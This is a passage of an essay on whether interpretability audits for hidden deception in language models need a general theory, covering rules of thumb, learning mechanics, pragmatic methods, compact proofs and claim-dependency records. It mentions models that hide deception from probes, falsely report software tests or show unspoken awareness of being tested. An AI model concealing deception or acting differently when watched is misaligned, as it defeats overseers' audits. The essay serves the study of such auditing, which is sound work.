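Whether the sixth step holds depends on which kind of general knowledge "general theory" means:

- **Rules of thumb** hold across most models, but nobody has to know why.
- **A theory of representation and computation** explains how trained networks encode information and use it.
- **A theory of training** derives such facts from the architecture, the data and the learning procedure.

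Auditors routinely use rules of thumb, such as reading activations from the middle layers because linear structure is usually clearest there. Lan and colleagues offer others as advice for forming hypotheses. One is that a network learns any sub-task that improves its predictions, even slightly. When a network learns to add, for example, adding each column separately gives the right answer whenever there is nothing to carry, as with 52 and 34. A researcher can therefore expect to find a component that does this, even if she doesn't know how the network carries.

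Audits also use parts of a theory of representation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, is useful only if the network represents features as directions and few of them are active at once.

An audit depends less on a theory of training. An auditor who is given a finished network and told nothing about how it was trained can still train an SAE on it, patch its activations and steer it. A negative result from her deception probe is evidence only if the network represents deception as a direction, but her measurements would be the same even if theorists were wrong about why training favours directions.

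She does need a claim about training to estimate how much deception her tool misses, because she has to assume that deception leaves the same traces whether it arises in ordinary training or is planted deliberately. The sixth step is therefore right about rules of thumb and partly right about representation. It is mostly wrong about training, except where a clean verdict depends on evidence from planted flaws.

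### The case for mathematics first

Rules of thumb come from models researchers have already studied, and they can fail without warning on a larger one. In *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, Becker-Kahn thinks it plausible that interpretability will need a much more general mathematical theory than exists today to become truly reliable on large models.

His main example is algebraic topology, which uses algebra to describe shapes. It grew out of intuitions such as the idea that a shape can have room for a sphere but not for the solid ball inside that sphere, as the shell of a hollow ball does. To make such ideas rigorous, mathematicians first had to work out tedious details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle whose corners have a fixed order. This gave them a toolkit that works on shapes nobody has studied before, and an auditor would like to have the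 same for networks. The example also suggests that a theory's early stages need not look like its eventual uses, so work on toy networks may be more relevant to deception than it seems.

Becker-Kahn himself raises the main objection, that rigorous mathematics is slow. Engineers change how they build networks faster than mathematicians can prove theorems about them. He expects a theory to take many experienced researchers many years, so an auditor who has to judge a model this month can't wait for one. He thinks the plan has a real chance only if dangerous AI is still a long way off.

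He also wonders whether a trained network is "natural" enough to have the kind of mathematical description that physics has. One commenter replied that networks are physical systems like any other, and that researchers already have many general theories of deep learning but have not connected them. Another knew of no rigorous theory in the field that had led to significant practical results, despite many attempts to find one.

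Becker-Kahn says that mathematics tends toward the questions it is best placed to answer. Even with more time, mathematicians might therefore develop an excellent theory of deep learning that has no bearing on whether a model is deceiving anyone.

### A theory of training as a partner

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. They can point to practical results, such as a method for choosing the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Under the standard set-up, the best rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers can't simply reuse a small network's rate on a larger one. Theorists found a way to scale the network's settings that keeps the best rate nearly constant, so developers can now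 find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and interpretability to support each other, much as physics and biology do. Interpretability researchers discover phenomena for theorists to explain, such as "induction heads", components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Nichani and others later proved that training produces induction heads in a greatly simplified two-layer transformer.

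In return, theorists could examine four assumptions that Simon and colleagues identify at the core of interpretability, to learn when each holds, when it fails, and whether it follows from the training process and the statistics of the data. The questions in the table show what an auditor could gain.

| Assumption | Meaning | A question for a theory of training |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Features correspond to directions in activation space | How common must a fact be in the training data before a network stores it linearly? |
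| Locality | Features and circuits belong to particular components | When does training create backups that hide a cause from ablation? |
| Sparsity | Each feature or circuit matters on only a small share of inputs | Which kinds of data lead to features that are active together too often for an SAE to separate? |
| Compositionality | Complex computations consist of simpler parts | When does a model deceive by combining ordinary parts, with no separate signature of deception? |

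Suppose theorists showed that a network stores a concept as a direction once the concept appears in at least one in 10,000 training documents. An auditor could then count documents instead of assuming linearity. If only one in a million documents involved false reports about software tests, she would know not to rely on a linear probe to detect them. She could use a theory of training to decide when to trust her tools, but she would still need to do the audit.

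Simon and colleagues also review evidence that networks trained in different ways develop similar internal representations. As language models improve, their representations grow more like those of vision models. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If deception also looked alike in different models, an auditor could use confirmed cases from one model to estimate what her tool misses in another. But Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Two models could also be very similar overall and still differ in the few directions she cares about.

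The kind of theory Simon and colleagues describe, learning mechanics, has limits as a basis for audits. They favour accurate predictions about the average case over guarantees about the worst case, but an auditor may be looking for a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions. They also concede that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They point out how hard it would be to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, and "deceptive" is hardly easier to define than "dog". They expect the theory to take considerable time to reach large language models.

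### Reliable tools without a theory

Pragmatists prefer to start with tools that already work. Google DeepMind advises researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers should design more complex methods only when these fail. Google DeepMind also welcomes open-ended exploration, as long as it has a time limit and ends with a task that validates the findings. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this approach with work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, where simple steering proved more effective than complex methods.

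This approach gives auditors something they can use before the next release, and it exposes methods that don't work. It still relies on general knowledge, though mostly rules of thumb about which tools have worked on which tasks.

The weak point of relying on practical success is the choice of task. Lan and colleagues reply to the claim that practical success is enough by asking what counts as success. A method may steer a model well on a benchmark that leaves out important cases, and if deployment reveals this, researchers should test the method again on a better benchmark. But if the missing cases involve hidden deception, developers might never learn that the benchmark left them out.

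*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the approach also distorts research. Interpretability methods take more resources than black-box methods but have to beat them on the same tasks, so the methods that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. The paper gives natural language autoencoders as an example and considers them a failure on both counts. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the verbalizer may invent things. That verdict seems too harsh, since a verbalizer helped an automated auditor discover a planted objective without access to the training data.

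*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. It also reports progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. A commenter on Google DeepMind's strategy statement adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. These are good reasons to keep working on theory, but they don't show whether an auditor should trust the tools she has now.

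### Correcting tools and theory in turns

Researchers used thermometers and the theory of heat to correct each other, although neither was reliable at first. Something similar has begun in interpretability. SAEs are built on the assumption that features are single directions. Engels and colleagues helped correct that assumption by using SAEs to find that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.

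Thermometer makers started from two fixed points, the freezing and boiling of water, which people could recognise without a thermometer. The equivalent for audit tools would be networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. Lan and colleagues recommend Tracr, a program that turns a short human-written algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. They want tools to recover known mechanisms like these before anyone uses the tools on opaque models.

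Networks with scrambled weights could serve as a negative control. A good tool should find the algorithm in a Tracr network and report no learned mechanism in a scrambled one. But a scrambled network still passes on some patterns from its input, so researchers have to decide which findings count as false alarms.

Audit tools might agree at both fixed points but not in between, as thermometers with different liquids can. Suppose a probe and an SAE both find a counter in a Tracr network, and neither finds one in a scrambled network. They could still disagree about deception in a trained language model, and the results from the first two networks would not show which is right.

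Researchers can add reference points in between from facts about real models that they can check independently. Chanin and colleagues, for example, exposed gaps in SAE latents by using spelling, since everyone knows which words begin with S. But nobody has such a reference point for well-hidden deception, because a case can serve as one only after someone has confirmed it. An auditor may also have only days, while mutual correction takes years, as it did in the move from single neurons to SAEs.

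### Proofs about a single network

An auditor could avoid assumptions about representation altogether if she could prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had a single layer and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

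The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, which is manageable. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible prompts of just four tokens.

Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by working out how one of the networks solved the task. That network gives more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copies the number it attends to. They confirmed that the same description fitted all 151 networks.

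They used this description to design a calculation C that takes a network's weights W, and proved that for any weights in this architecture,

C(W) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights W.

Running C on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The researchers' interpretation helped them choose C, but the proof does not assume that the interpretation is right, so a wrong interpretation may make the minimum too low to be useful but will not make it false.

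To achieve this, the proof assumes that whatever the researchers could not explain does the greatest possible harm. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 points over every other answer. If the unexplained part can reduce that lead by at most 3, the network is certain to be right. If it could reduce the lead by 6, the proof must count the answer as wrong, even if a reduction that large never happens.

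Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees:

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and prove that the rest follow | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
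| Replace more of the attention calculation with approximations | 2 million | 31.6% |

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to using this method on larger networks. Suppose ten parts of a network each shift the lead by 1 point, up or down. If the directions are random, a lead of 5 will stay positive about 95% of the time. But a proof must allow for the worst case, in which all ten shifts reduce the lead, for a total of 10, so it can guarantee nothing. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

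They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. That would bring back a general claim that the unexplained parts of a network do not combine to do harm. This claim could be false for a network with a hidden mechanism for deception.

A proof also needs an exact definition of success. This is easy to give for picking the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula that identifies deceptive answers. And a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows failure on up to 4.7% of inputs, so it cannot rule out misconduct that happens once in a million sessions.

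Gross and colleagues have nevertheless shown that auditors can sometimes reach a verdict about one network without a general claim about representation. Their method can also be used to compare explanations, because among proofs of the same length, those based on interpretations that fitted the network more closely tended to give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, because more accurate explanations lead to tighter bounds and simpler ones to shorter proofs. So far, Gross and colleagues have applied the method only to a toy task and to transformers without MLP blocks, and they say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

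### Recording what a verdict depends on

Auditors of large models must still rely on assumptions for now, but they can write them down. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers link each claim to the evidence, assumptions and other claims that it depends on. A link can lead to a single plot or measurement instead of a whole paper, and researchers can mark it as weak or strong. Anyone can then trace a claim back through its supporting claims until they reach statements that everyone in the discussion accepts.

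Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit that shows why such detail matters. In their example, researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to recognise heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results and find the data and the patching procedure sound. But the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", they find that several of the components have little or no effect, or a negative one.

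This can happen whenever a model has a third option. Suppose the raw scores are 1 for "urgent", 2 for "non-urgent" and 3 for some unrelated word, which gives "urgent" a probability of 9%. If a patch lowers the unrelated word's score to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to 24%, even though "non-urgent" still scores 1 point higher than "urgent".

For a real verdict, take Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of unspoken test awareness in roughly 29% of the transcripts from its main test suite. A record might include these entries:

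| The verdict depends on the claim that… | Evidence or possible check | Does it need a general claim about networks? |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation branch is the right unit to count | Only 7.6% of single turns showed awareness, spoken or unspoken | No, this is a choice of definition |
| The grading model understood the verbalizer's sentences | People can reread a sample | No |
| The token at the start of each turn is a good place to look | Auditors can repeat the analysis on other tokens | No, if they check it in this model |
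| False alarms are as rare in tense test scenarios as in ordinary coding | The tool flagged seven of about 2,700 real turns, but the stakes were much lower | No, but a check requires real high-stakes sessions |
| The verbalizer describes the model's own suspicion and does not draw its own conclusions | Its reports changed as expected when researchers reworded tests or steered the model | Yes, that activations hold beliefs in a form another model can put into words |

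Auditors could check most of these entries in the model itself. Only the entry about the verbalizer requires a claim about how networks represent beliefs, and a reader who doubts that claim can see where it affects the verdict.

Lan and colleagues also suggest using probabilities to score claims. In a simple version, an auditor might give the five entries probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the entries are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 0.45. If new evidence lowers the probability for the entry on false alarms from 0.8 to 0.4, that chance falls to about 0.23. The verdict could still be true if one of these five reasons is false. Lan and colleagues propose a more flexible system, in which weighted rules connect claims that can be partly true, and they stress that its scores would only be suggestions for people to consider.

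Such records would also show readers when several tools share an assumption. The chains for a probe, an SAE and a steering vector would all lead back to the claim that the network represents the concept as a direction. If someone refuted that claim, the system would mark every claim that depends on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims.

The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues have yet to gather the community of active users it would need. They accept that no record will be complete, and that researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on, so each could keep a separate version. A record also can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. For example, the researchers who first probed the Othello network for black and white stones would probably not have listed "the network represents colour, not ownership" as an assumption, because the alternative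 had not occurred to them.
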